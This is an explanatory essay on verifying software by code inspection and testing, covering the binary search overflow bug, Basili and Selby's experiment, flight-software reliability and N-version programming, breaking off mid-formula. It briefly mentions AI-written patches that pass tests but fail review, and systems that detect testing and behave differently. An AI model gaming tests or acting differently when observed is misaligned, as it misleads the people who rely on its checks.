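# Verifying intelligent systems: testing behaviour and inspecting code

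## Inspecting a program and testing it: the terms and the limits of each

Verifying a computer system means finding out whether it does what its makers and users need. Engineers do this in two broad ways. They can inspect how the system works inside, by reading its code, proving theorems about it or analysing its internal states, or they can test it by running it on chosen inputs and judging the results. Most working software goes through some of both, but the decision to release a program usually depends on test results.

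The same choice is harder for artificial intelligence. A routine that sorts a list has a short definition of success and code that a programmer can read. A trained neural network has neither. Its behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical parameters, which are adjusted by a training process rather than written by a person. Researchers who want to know how capable or safe such a system is have therefore relied on tests. They must decide which tasks to choose, who judges whether an answer is right, and how far success on some tasks implies success on others. Software engineers have argued about these issues for more than half a century, and their programs are small enough to show clearly where inspection and testing each fail.

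### The terms

A specification defines which outputs or behaviours count as correct for every input the system may receive. For example, the specification for a program that searches a sorted list might require that, given a list in ascending order and a key, the program returns the key's position if the key is present and otherwise reports that it is absent.

Inspection means judging a system from its code, design or internal workings, through human reading, mathematical proof or analysis of a model's internals. Industry also uses the word more narrowly. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), a syllabus for certifying software testers, uses it only for the most formal kind of group review, in which the author of the work may not lead the review or take its notes.

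A behavioural test judges a system only by what it does on the inputs it receives. These inputs form the test set, which is finite but has to represent all the inputs the system may meet. The oracle is whatever decides if an output is right, such as a rule, a reference program or a human judge. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter of a standard guide to the software engineering profession, similarly defines testing as running a program on finitely many cases, selected from a usually infinite domain, and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour. The chapter also separates a fault, the defect in the code, from a failure, the wrong behaviour that a user sees. A fault can remain in a program for years without producing a failure.

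White-box work, unlike black-box work, is done with access to the system's internals. This distinction is separate from the one between inspection and testing, because a tester may read the code to pick better inputs and still judge the program only by its outputs. ISTQB uses "white-box testing" in this sense, while writers on AI often use the term for something closer to inspection.

### A fault that survived a proof and a test

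Binary search finds a key in a sorted array roughly the way a person finds a word in a dictionary. The program checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the key, and repeats. Two indices, `low` and `high`, mark the ends of the range still being searched, and one line computes the middle: `mid = (low + high) / 2`. If the middle entry is smaller than the key, `low` moves to `mid + 1`; if it is larger, `high` moves to `mid - 1`.

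That line is wrong, as Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* on Google's research blog. Bloch had written the version in Java's standard library himself. An ordinary Java integer has 32 bits and cannot exceed $2^{31}-1$, or 2,147,483,647. When `low + high` exceeds that limit, the sum wraps round to a negative number, and halving it gives a negative index. A Java program that uses this index stops with an error. In C, the program reads outside the array, with unpredictable results.

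In a search for a key near the end of an array of 1.5 billion entries, the first midpoint is 749,999,999. The entry there is smaller than the key, so `low` becomes 750,000,000 while `high` stays at 1,499,999,999. Their sum is 2,249,999,999, which the machine stores as −2,044,967,297, so the second midpoint is about minus one billion. A key near the start of the same array causes no error, because `high` drops at once and the sums stay small enough to store correctly.

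Small test arrays never come near the limit. Bloch puts the danger at $2^{30}$ elements (roughly a billion) and above. The exact threshold is one element higher, because in an array of $2^{30}$ elements the two indices add up to at most $2^{31}-2$, which still fits. With one more element, the program fails only if the key is larger than every entry except possibly the last. An array of that size takes more than four gigabytes, which was not feasible when Jon Bentley published his version of the program in the textbook *Programming Pearls* in 1986. The fault was then in the Java library for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

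Bentley had proved his program correct before testing it. Proofs about loops rest on an invariant, a statement that remains true each time round. For binary search, the invariant is that the key, if it is in the array at all, lies between `low` and `high`. The proof also needs `mid` to lie between them. Bentley justified this step by observing that the line sets `mid` to the average of the two ends, rounded down. This is true for mathematical integers, but it is false for 32-bit integers when the sum overflows. The proof therefore holds for a machine with unbounded integers, while the program runs on a machine with 32-bit integers.

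A proof that modelled 32-bit arithmetic would have failed at the line that computes the midpoint. Its author would have had to limit the length of the array or rewrite the line, for instance as `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never produces a number larger than `high`. Machine-checked proof, in which software verifies every step, makes errors in the reasoning much less likely, but a person still chooses the model of the machine.

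Bloch also offered a repair for C and C++, but in 2008 Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed out that the C standard did not guarantee it would work, because the standard leaves the result of an overflowing signed addition undefined. According to *a survey of binary search*, programmers have also disputed whether the original mistake lies in the algorithm or in the integer type. The specification ought to settle that, but nobody had written down which array sizes it covered. If it covers every array that Java can hold, the program is faulty. If it covers only arrays of up to a billion entries, the program was correct and the people who gave it larger ones misused it.

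### Why nobody can try every input

Testing every possible input to avoid such trouble would take too long, even for one line of code. The midpoint line takes two 32-bit numbers, so it has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 585 years. Testing only the pairs that can occur in a search, those with $0 \le low \le high$, would still take about 73 years.

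Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist and one of the founders of the study of program correctness, made the argument in *Notes on Structured Programming* using the example of a computer at his university. It had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, and there are $2^{54}$ such multiplications. He estimated that trying them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he assumed a slower rate and arrived at 30,000 years. A machine doing a billion multiplications a second would finish in about seven months, but word lengths have grown since, and the same exercise for 64-bit integers has $2^{128}$ cases.

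The multiplier will perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life. Dijkstra argued that all of them must still be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones a program will need, and programmers want to think about "the product" of two numbers without caring which numbers they are. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can check only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. This is the reasoning behind his best-known remark, that testing serves to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

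Testing can, however, prove a function correct if it has few enough possible inputs to try them all, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis (2023) says this is possible for a black box only if it has finitely many inputs and no memory of earlier ones, like a simple logic circuit. For any other black box, one bad run refutes a claim such as "every state the system can reach is safe", but no number of good runs can prove it.

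Dijkstra concluded that one must stop treating the mechanism as a black box, not that testing is useless. Someone who understands the structure of a multiplier can argue that if certain cases work then all the others must, so reasoning can replace most of the tests. In *On the reliability of programs* he went further and saw no reason why the number of tests software needs could not eventually fall to zero. Bentley's binary search counts against that hope. A proof faithful to 32-bit arithmetic would have caught the fault, but somebody has to know which facts about the machine belong in the proof, and running the program is one way to find out. Bloch himself concluded that proving a program correct is not enough and that one has to test it too.

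### What inspection cannot do in general

Inspection also has a limit, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in a paper published in 1953. No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do. The theorem applies to whether a program ever crashes and whether it returns the right answer on every input. It does not apply to whether the program's text contains a loop, because that depends on how the program is written rather than on what it does.

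No analyser can always decide whether a variable keeps the same value throughout a run. Schwartzbach, in *Lecture Notes on Static Analysis*, shows this by supposing that one could. It is given a program that sets `x` to 17, simulates some other computation, and then sets `x` to 18 if that computation finishes. The variable stays at 17 exactly when the computation runs for ever, so the analyser could decide whether any computation halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

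Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker, but it allows proofs about particular programs. People have proved many programs correct, often by writing them from the start in a form that makes the proof manageable. The theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory; a real computer has finitely many states, but far too many to enumerate. The theorem also allows automatic tools that sometimes fail to reach an answer. *Static Program Analysis*, by Møller and Schwartzbach, describes analyses that cover every possible execution of a program without running it, by approximating its behaviour. Such a tool, checking for overflow, would warn about every line where it could not show that overflow is impossible. It would therefore miss no overflow, and it would flag Bentley's midpoint line. But it would also flag many harmless additions, and a programmer who has checked hundreds of false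 alarms may well dismiss the real one.

### Choosing the test set

A test set can hold only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so its usefulness depends almost entirely on which inputs testers choose. They have several methods for choosing, and binary search is a suitable program for trying each one.

Equivalence partitioning divides the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and tests one input from each. According to ISTQB, the theory is that if one member of a class exposes a defect, so will any other. A tester of binary search would naturally separate empty arrays, arrays with one entry and arrays with many, and within these separate keys that are present from keys that are absent. An array of ten entries and an array of 1.5 billion then fall into the same class, as the specification implies they should, even though the program treats them differently. The method therefore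 fails where the tester is wrong about which inputs the program treats alike.

Boundary value analysis tests the edges of the classes, because programmers make more mistakes there. Suppose a condition should read `x ≤ 10` and the programmer typed `x = 10`. Tests at 10 and 11, the boundary and its neighbour across it, both pass. ISTQB also describes a more rigorous version that adds the neighbour on the near side, and the test at 9 catches the mistake. The method would also have exposed the overflow if applied literally to the length of an array. It requires a test with the longest array that Java permits, about two billion entries, and searching for a key near the end of that array triggers the failure. For most of the time the fault existed, few people had a machine that could hold an array that long.

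Coverage is a white-box measure. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of the possible jumps between statements that they take. Full coverage ensures that the tests run all the code, but they can still miss a fault in it. For example, searching the array 10, 20, 30 for 25 and then for 20 executes every statement of the binary search and takes every branch, yet the faulty line works correctly all three times it runs. ISTQB warns of such data-dependent defects and gives the example of a division that fails only when the denominator is zero.

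A tester can also sample at random from the program's operational profile, the mix of inputs it will meet in use. SWEBOK notes that this yields statistical estimates of reliability, which the other methods do not. The number of tests needed to support a given claim of reliability has to be calculated separately, and for flight software it is discouragingly large. The estimate also holds only for the profile that produced it. Billion-element arrays were inconceivable in the 1980s but, by Bloch's account, common at Google in 2006, so unchanged code was receiving inputs that a 1980s profile would have left out.

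ISTQB treats the guesses of experienced testers as a separate family of techniques, which can find defects that systematic techniques miss. For example, a tester who has dealt with an integer overflow bug is more likely to check whether adding two indices can overflow.

### When no oracle exists

A test also needs a verdict. This is easy for binary search. If the program returns a position, the tester checks that the key is there, and if it reports the key absent, the tester scans the whole array. Many programs have no such easy check. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden and treat an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a sequence of inputs and observed responses. The function may be partial, giving no verdict on some sequences. They compare it with a hypothetical "ground truth" that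 is always right. A sound oracle never accepts wrong behaviour, a complete one never rejects right behaviour, and in general no practical oracle is both.

The survey by Barr and colleagues sorts oracles by origin. Some come from a formal specification, and testers derive others from sources such as an earlier version of the same program. Some are implicit and rely on the fact that a crash is wrong whatever the program is for. An implicit oracle catches the overflow in Java because the program stops with an error, but in C the same fault may produce a plausible wrong answer that the oracle misses. When none of these oracles is available, a person judges whether the output is correct, and the survey observes that most testing in industry works this way.

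In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the American computer scientist Elaine Weyuker defines a program as non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if one exists in theory but working out the right answer is too difficult in practice. Many of the most useful programs are non-testable because people write them to get answers they do not already have, such as a simulation of the weather or a million digits of a constant.

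Weyuker's remedies are partial. One is to run simple cases whose answers are known and trust that the hard ones behave similarly, an assumption that failed for binary search. Another is to write a pseudo-oracle, a second program built independently to the same specification, and compare its outputs with those of the first. If they disagree, at least one program is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because programmers who learn from the same books make the same mistakes, as Bentley and Bloch did when they wrote the same faulty line. Later researchers added metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between several outputs when no single output can be checked. For example, a tester can check that the sine of 1.3 equals the sine of $\pi - 1.3$ without knowing either value. Similarly, appending a larger number to the end of a sorted array should not change where a search finds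 an earlier, unrepeated entry. A program can satisfy every such relation and still be wrong, but a single violation shows that it contains an error.

### From verdicts to scores

A program that must be correct gets a verdict. A system that translates, plans or plays chess does some tasks better than others, and its evaluators have to boil many results down to one figure. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, sets out how. Let $M$ be a set of tasks and $R(\pi,\mu)$ the measured performance of a system $\pi$ on a task $\mu$. Since the system, the task or the measurement may involve chance, the formulas use the expected value $\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$, the average over repeated trials. The worst-case score is the result on the task that the system does worst:

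$$\Phi_{\min}(\pi, M) = \min_{\mu \in M} \mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

The average-case score gives each task a probability $p(\mu)$ and adds up the weighted results:

$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

A search scores 1 if it returns the right answer and 0 otherwise. If one search in a billion triggers the overflow, the faulty binary search has an average-case score of 0.999999999 and a worst-case score of 0.

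The two scores require different kinds of evidence. A tester who samples tasks according to $p$ can estimate the average, and the estimate improves as the sample grows. The worst result in a sample shows only that the true worst case is at least that bad. Establishing that nothing worse exists requires reasoning about the system's structure or trying every task. Theorists who analyse algorithms on paper therefore tend to report worst cases. Hernández-Orallo writes that AI systems have become too complex and unpredictable for such analysis, so evaluators have turned to black-box tests and therefore to averages. Sifakis argued in 2023 that only black-box testing could be applied to neural networks. He accepted that one can in principle trace values through a network layer by layer, but thought the networks too complex and nonlinear for anyone to extract a usable model of their behaviour that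 way.

An average also depends heavily on $p$. The no-free-lunch theorems show that, under some weightings of all possible problems, no method beats any other on average, so a claim that one system is better than another always depends on an assumption about which tasks matter and how much. Units can also distort the result. If one task is scored from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second dominates the average. Hernández-Orallo also notes that research teams often pick the tasks on which they evaluate their own method. Their choice can tilt $p$ so far towards the method's strengths that the published average is in effect its best case.

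## Code reading compared with testing: Basili and Selby's 1987 experiment

The binary search fault survived both a proof and a set of tests, but one case cannot show how often each method fails. Victor Basili and Richard Selby, computer scientists at the University of Maryland, tried to measure this in an experiment they ran between 1982 and 1984. They gave people faulty programs and counted the faults that each person found by reading the code or by running it. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) describes the experiment, and a journal version appeared in 1987.

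### The people, the programs and the faults

Seventy-four people took part, in three groups. The first two groups, 29 people in 1982 and 13 in 1983, were students on a software design course at Maryland who averaged less than two years of professional experience. The third group, in 1984, was 32 professionals from NASA and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation who wrote ground software for satellites. They averaged ten years of experience and had mostly relied on functional testing.

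Each person tested three of the four programs. The text formatter had 169 lines and nine faults, the plotting routine had 145 lines and six faults, and the set of list-handling routines had 147 lines and seven faults. The largest program, which maintained a database of bibliographic references, had 365 lines and twelve faults.

Only some of these 34 faults were planted. The original programmers had made all the faults in the list routines and the database program during development, and the experimenters put the database faults back after they had been corrected. The formatter and the plotter contained both original and planted faults.

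### The three techniques

Code readers had the specification and the source code but did not run the program. They used a method called "stepwise abstraction", in which they wrote down what each of the smallest blocks of code does, combined these descriptions into descriptions of larger blocks, and continued until they had a description of the whole program to compare with the specification.

Functional testers had the specification and a program they could run, but not the code. They chose inputs by equivalence partitioning and boundary value analysis. Structural testers had the code and a description of the input format, and wrote tests until they had executed all or nearly all statements. They received the specification only after that, and used it to judge the outputs they had already collected.

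One fault in the list routines shows how the techniques differ. The routine `FIRST` should return the first element of a list, or zero if the list is empty. The code returns zero whenever the length is at most one, so it gives the wrong answer for a list containing only the number 7. A careful reader will write that the code "returns zero for lists of length zero or one" and notice that this conflicts with the specification. A functional tester who tries the shortest non-empty list will see the wrong output. A structural tester can execute every statement with an empty list and a list of three elements and still miss the fault, because both answers will be right.

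### How the design separates technique from talent

Assigning each technique to a different group of people would make the comparison unreliable, because programmers vary a great deal (participants found anywhere from none to eight faults in a program) and a few strong members would make their group's technique look good. Having each person apply all three techniques to the same program would not work either, because anyone who has read a program knows some of its faults before starting to test it.

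Basili and Selby therefore had each person use every technique once, each time on a different program. This is a fractional factorial design. "Factorial" means that the experimenters vary several factors together, here technique, program and level of expertise; the word has a different sense in a factorial test, which scores several abilities separately. Three techniques and three programs make nine combinations, and the design is fractional because each person carries out only three of them. Three of the professionals had these assignments:

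| Person | Text formatter | List routines | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | structural | functional | reading |
| S2 | functional | reading | structural |
| S8 | reading | structural | functional |

Every technique occurs once in each row and once in each column. Suppose that a person's score is the sum of a general mean $\mu$, an effect $\tau$ of the technique, an effect $\beta$ of the program, an effect $\delta$ of the person, and random error. Leaving out the error, the average of the three reading scores is

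$$\mu + \tau_{R} + \frac{\beta_1+\beta_3+\beta_4}{3} + \frac{\delta_1+\delta_2+\delta_8}{3}$$

The average for functional testing is the same except that $\tau_F$ replaces $\tau_R$. Subtracting it from the average for code reading leaves $\tau_R - \tau_F$, the difference between the techniques. A hard program or a gifted programmer changes both averages by the same amount, so neither affects the difference.

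This cancellation is exact only if the effects are additive. Reading might work better on some programs than on others, so the full statistical model also has terms for such interactions. Basili and Selby could estimate them because every combination of technique, program and level of expertise occurred in each group.

Everyone in a group tested the same program on the same day, so nobody could tell a colleague about its faults before the colleague tested it. As a result, differences between programs may partly reflect differences between days. The comparison of techniques avoids this problem because each group used all three techniques every day.

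### What they found

| Group | Faults found per program: reading / functional / structural | Faults found per hour: reading / functional / structural |
|---|---|---|
| 29 students, 1982 | 4.10 / 4.45 / 3.28 | 1.9 / 1.6 / 1.4 |
| 13 students, 1983 | 3.00 / 3.77 / 3.08 | 0.6 / 1.2 / 1.2 |
| 32 professionals, 1984 | 5.09 / 4.47 / 3.25 | 3.3 / 1.8 / 1.8 |

Code reading was clearly the best technique for the professionals. Basili and Selby estimated that it found 1.24 more faults per program than the average of the two kinds of testing (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75), and about 1.5 more per hour. Functional testing found 1.11 more faults per program than structural testing, but no more per hour.

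The students' results were different. The 1982 group did equally well with code reading and functional testing, but found about one fault fewer with structural testing. The 1983 group showed no statistically significant difference between the techniques, though a group of 13 could have revealed only a large one. The techniques did not differ significantly in faults found per hour in either group.

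Averaged over all three groups, readers found 54.1% of the faults and functional testers 54.6%. The evidence in favour of reading therefore comes from the professionals. Experience may have made them better readers, but they also used a different programming language and a different selection of programs from either student group. Years of experience correlated only weakly with the number of faults a person found (0.22).

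The professionals' advantage in speed also depended partly on one program. Readers were especially fast on the list routines. The listing shows that in four of these routines, including `FIRST`, the author treated the variable holding the list's length as if it were one larger than the true length. A reader who notices this once can find the other three faults quickly, which may explain their speed. On the much longer database program, the professionals found an average of only 3.4 of the twelve faults, whatever technique they used.

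The techniques also caught different kinds of fault. Readers found 47% of interface faults, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, compared with 31% for functional testers and 25% for structural testers. Functional testers found 67% of control faults, which send the program down the wrong path, compared with 43% for readers and 49% for structural testers. Structural testers were weakest on faults of omission, where the programmer has left something out, probably because a tester cannot aim to execute a statement that does not exist.

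Structural testing did badly despite nearly complete coverage. Functional and structural testers executed 97% of the statements on average, and the share a person executed did not correlate with the number of faults that person found. The testers' inputs made 68% of the faults visible in the output, but they noticed only about 70% of those. This is a mild form of the oracle problem, since the testers had the specification but still accepted wrong outputs as right.

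The professionals believed they had found about 75% of the faults but had found 50%. Code readers' estimates followed the number of faults they had found fairly closely, whereas functional testers' estimates were unrelated to the number they had found. The professionals nevertheless preferred functional testing because they thought it was the most effective technique.

### Fagan's inspections

The best-known earlier evidence for reading came from IBM. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) described a formal group procedure, usually for four people: a moderator, the designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester. After an introductory session, the participants study the material alone. They then meet, and one of them, usually the programmer, paraphrases the work piece by piece while the others look for errors. They record each error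 without trying to fix it, and stop after two hours because attention fades. The author then corrects the errors, and the moderator checks the corrections.

The insurance company Aetna inspected a program of 4,439 statements. The inspections revealed 82% of all the errors found, and testing the program's separate parts revealed the rest. Later tests and six months of use revealed no more. The project took 46.5 programmer-days, while the company's estimating program had predicted 62.

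That 82% is not comparable with the 54% for Basili and Selby's readers. Basili and Selby knew how many faults their programs were supposed to contain, whereas Fagan could count only the errors that came to light. The Aetna inspectors also worked as a team, inspected the design as well as the code, and went first, so testers could find only the errors the inspectors had left. The Aetna case shows that inspection can remove most known errors early, but not how many errors testers would have found in the same program without inspection. Fagan estimated that correcting errors early costs between a tenth and a hundredth as much as correcting them late in a project.

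### Which findings held

Two earlier experiments had produced different results, as Lott and Rombach summarise in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (1996). In 1976, William Hetzel tested the techniques on 39 students and professionals and found reading inferior to testing. In 1978, Glenford Myers found no significant difference between the techniques in a study of 59 IBM developers, although reviewing code in teams of three took the most time per fault. Basili and Selby reused a program from each experiment, so the programs alone cannot explain the disagreement. However, their readers followed a more systematic method than Myers's did.

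Kamsties and Lott (1995), in *An empirical evaluation of three defect-detection techniques*, repeated the Maryland experiment twice with German students and also had them locate each fault in the code. This mattered because a tester who sees a wrong output still has to find its cause, while a reader has usually found it already. In the second run, the techniques did not differ significantly in the share of failures observed. Readers needed very little extra time to locate the faults, but functional testers had been so much faster at the start that they were still the fastest overall.

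Roper, Wood and Miller (1997), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, used 47 students and again found the techniques broadly similar, though their ranking depended on the program and its faults. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, ran the largest series, with eight replications and 455 students in Spain and Uruguay. Code reading came last in all six replications that included it.

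| Experiment | Reading | Functional | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hetzel | 37% | 48% | 47% (mixed with functional) |
| Myers | 38% | 30% | 36% |
| Basili and Selby | 54% | 55% | 41% |
| Kamsties and Lott | 44% | 44% | 35% |
| Roper and colleagues | 43% | 55% | 58% |
| Juristo and colleagues | 47% | 79% | 78% |

The first five rows come from Miller's *Applying Meta-Analytical Procedures to Software Engineering Experiments* (1998). Miller tried to combine the experiments' results into one estimate but concluded that they varied too much for any combined figure to be reliable.

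The high figures in the last row partly reflect the scoring. Juristo and colleagues credited testers with any fault their inputs could expose, even if they didn't notice it, but credited readers only with faults they reported. If their testers overlooked visible failures as often as those in Maryland, the 79% would fall to about 55%, and testing would still be ahead but by a much smaller margin.

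These later experiments therefore did not reproduce the advantage of reading, at least among students, and none of them repeated the comparison with professionals. They only partly reproduced the weakness of structural testing. It disappeared in the two most recent experiments, which required testers to take every branch instead of just executing every statement, but Kamsties and Lott's structural testers did no better with even stricter coverage rules. The most consistent result is that one person using one technique on a small program misses a large share of its faults, often half or more.

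This makes combinations attractive. Roper and colleagues found the techniques "consistently much more effective" together than alone. Part of such a gain comes from using two people. If each finds half the faults, independently of the other, together they find three quarters. A fair test would therefore compare a reader and a tester with two testers. The Maryland data give some reason to expect the mixed pair to do better, because the techniques differed in the kinds of fault they found. Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006) compared 12 studies in *What do we know about defect detection methods*, found the evidence somewhat inconclusive, and recommended inspection for requirements and designs, and testing for code.

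### Why most projects still rely on tests

Several conditions in Maryland favoured reading. The programs were short enough for one person to understand in an afternoon, and notes in the listings marked the supporting routines that readers could ignore. All the faults were in the source code rather than in the compiler, the machine or another program. However, the code had almost no explanatory comments, which Basili and Selby called a worst case for readers. On balance, reading probably loses more of its effectiveness than testing does as programs grow, because understanding one part of a large system may require knowledge of many others.

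Inspection time grows with program size too. Fagan's rates imply that inspecting and correcting a thousand lines of systems code takes 90 to 100 person-hours, so a million lines would take one person around fifty working years. Programs also keep changing, and Fagan advised a complete reinspection whenever corrections had altered more than 5% of the material.

Writing a set of tests takes effort, but a machine can then run them after every change with little further work. Programmers call this regression testing because it catches changes that break something that used to work. The experiments did not measure this benefit, since their participants tested each program once, by hand. Automation also reduces the problem, recorded in the experiments, of testers overlooking incorrect output. Once someone has stored the correct output for an input, a machine can compare the actual output with it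 on every run and will not miss a difference.

Running a program also tests parts that its programmers did not write and may never have seen, such as libraries, the operating system and the hardware. Someone reading the code has to assume how these parts behave, and the assumption can be wrong, as Bentley's was about integers. A team that needs more testing can also buy more machines, which is easier than finding more skilled code readers.

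Deadlines also discourage code reading. Fagan warned that the pressure of immediate work tends to cause inspections to be postponed or skipped, and twenty years later Lott and Rombach wrote that developers under pressure abandon reading unless they are convinced of its value. Many projects still ask a colleague to read each change before accepting it. This practice has new importance now that AI writes patches that can pass the tests but fail review. A reader can notice a missing case that nobody thought to test, which rerunning the automated tests would not reveal.

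## Flight software: how much testing a reliability claim needs

When a machine can rerun tests with little effort, a team might try to show that a program is reliable by running it enough times without a failure. This is difficult in aviation, where "catastrophic failure conditions" in a civil transport aircraft must occur less than once per billion ($10^9$) hours of flight.

That target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that if a system fails at exactly this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also carries several systems that could cause a disaster, so their risks add up.

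### The rule for failure-free runs

Suppose that a program fails on any one run with probability $p$, and that the runs are independent. It then passes $n$ runs in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean runs, testers can rule out a given $p$ with confidence $1-\alpha$ if a program that bad would have had at most a probability $\alpha$ of passing them all:

$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln\alpha}{p}$$

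For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $-\ln\alpha$ is about 3, so testers need about $3/p$ clean runs. To rule out a failure probability of 0.001, they need 2,995. The 95% means that a program failing once in a thousand runs would pass such a test at most one time in twenty, not that the program has a 95% chance of being good enough.

For a program that runs continuously, the failure rate per hour, $\lambda$, replaces $p$, and the chance of surviving $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Ruling out a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour therefore takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would take 340 years. If one copy fails, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours, provided the testers leave the program unchanged. If they repair it, they have a new program and strictly should start again.

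The test runs must come from the conditions in which the program will be used, as with any estimate based on an operational profile. A landing program that fails only on icy runways will pass any number of tests on dry ones. For the same reason, the rule does not cover a system that can detect when it is being tested and behaves differently. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody knows how to convert a program's measured reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

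### Why repairs and good records do not close the gap

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight. A tester with one copy of a system that just met this target would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the average wait would be 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers rarely have more than ten.

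Butler and Finelli then asked whether testers could save time by repairing faults as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. Reliability growth models do this by fitting a curve to a program's failure record. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve and calculated that the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. Even this estimate assumes that the curve holds far beyond the data and that every repair works.

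Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the test record of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the time spent on testing was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the ones that remain are harder to find and less worth removing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

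They also calculated what an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program should believe after a clean test. Their calculation is Bayesian: it starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the evidence. With a prior meant to represent complete ignorance, the chance that a program with $t_0$ clean hours behind it will survive another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

Software that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand, so an even chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion failure-free hours of testing first. A developer's good record adds little. If a method has produced ultra-reliable software in all of ten earlier projects, the corresponding estimate of the probability that it will do so in the next is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that it won't.

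### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers guard against hardware failure by installing several copies of a component and using the majority output. This doesn't work with copies of one program, because they all contain the same faults. In the 1970s computer scientists therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs to the same specification. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two fail on the same input. If each version fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of this is about $3p^2$. A system of three versions that each fail once in a million runs would then fail about three times in a trillion.

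*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

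Six of the programs never failed, and all were right on more than 99% of the inputs. However, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, puts the expected number of such inputs at 127 if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the programs failed.

Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. One condition depended on whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at the chosen point is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. The student with the most experience of real-time programming also shared several faults with others.

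This can happen even when people make different mistakes, as long as some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on an independently chosen tenth of these and on no others. Each version then fails once in 1,000 runs. If failures were independent across all inputs, a given pair would fail together once in a million runs. The pair actually fails together once in 10,000, because all their failures fall within the same 1% of inputs.

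Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small application and did not show N-version programming to be useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the same specification to AI coding agents and obtaining 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped, which supports Knight and Leveson's caution. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three averaged 131 failures. If failures had been independent, groups of three would have averaged less than one. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson believed that ambiguity had not contributed to the failures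 in their experiment.

A developer also cannot establish by experiment that a particular set of versions fails independently enough. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still probably show no joint failure, and the developer might wrongly conclude that they were independent. Directly measuring how often versions fail together takes as long as testing one ultra-reliable program.

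### What other evidence can add

People who have designed, reviewed and perhaps proved parts of a program already know something about its reliability, but it is hard to give that knowledge a weight without assuming the conclusion. In conservative Bayesian methods, assessors state only a limited belief, such as a probability $\theta$ that the program contains no dangerous fault. The methods then fill in the rest of the prior to make the prediction as pessimistic as possible.

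If the program does contain a fault that causes failures at rate $\lambda$, the chance of surviving $t$ clean hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The probability of a failure in the next hour is then at most

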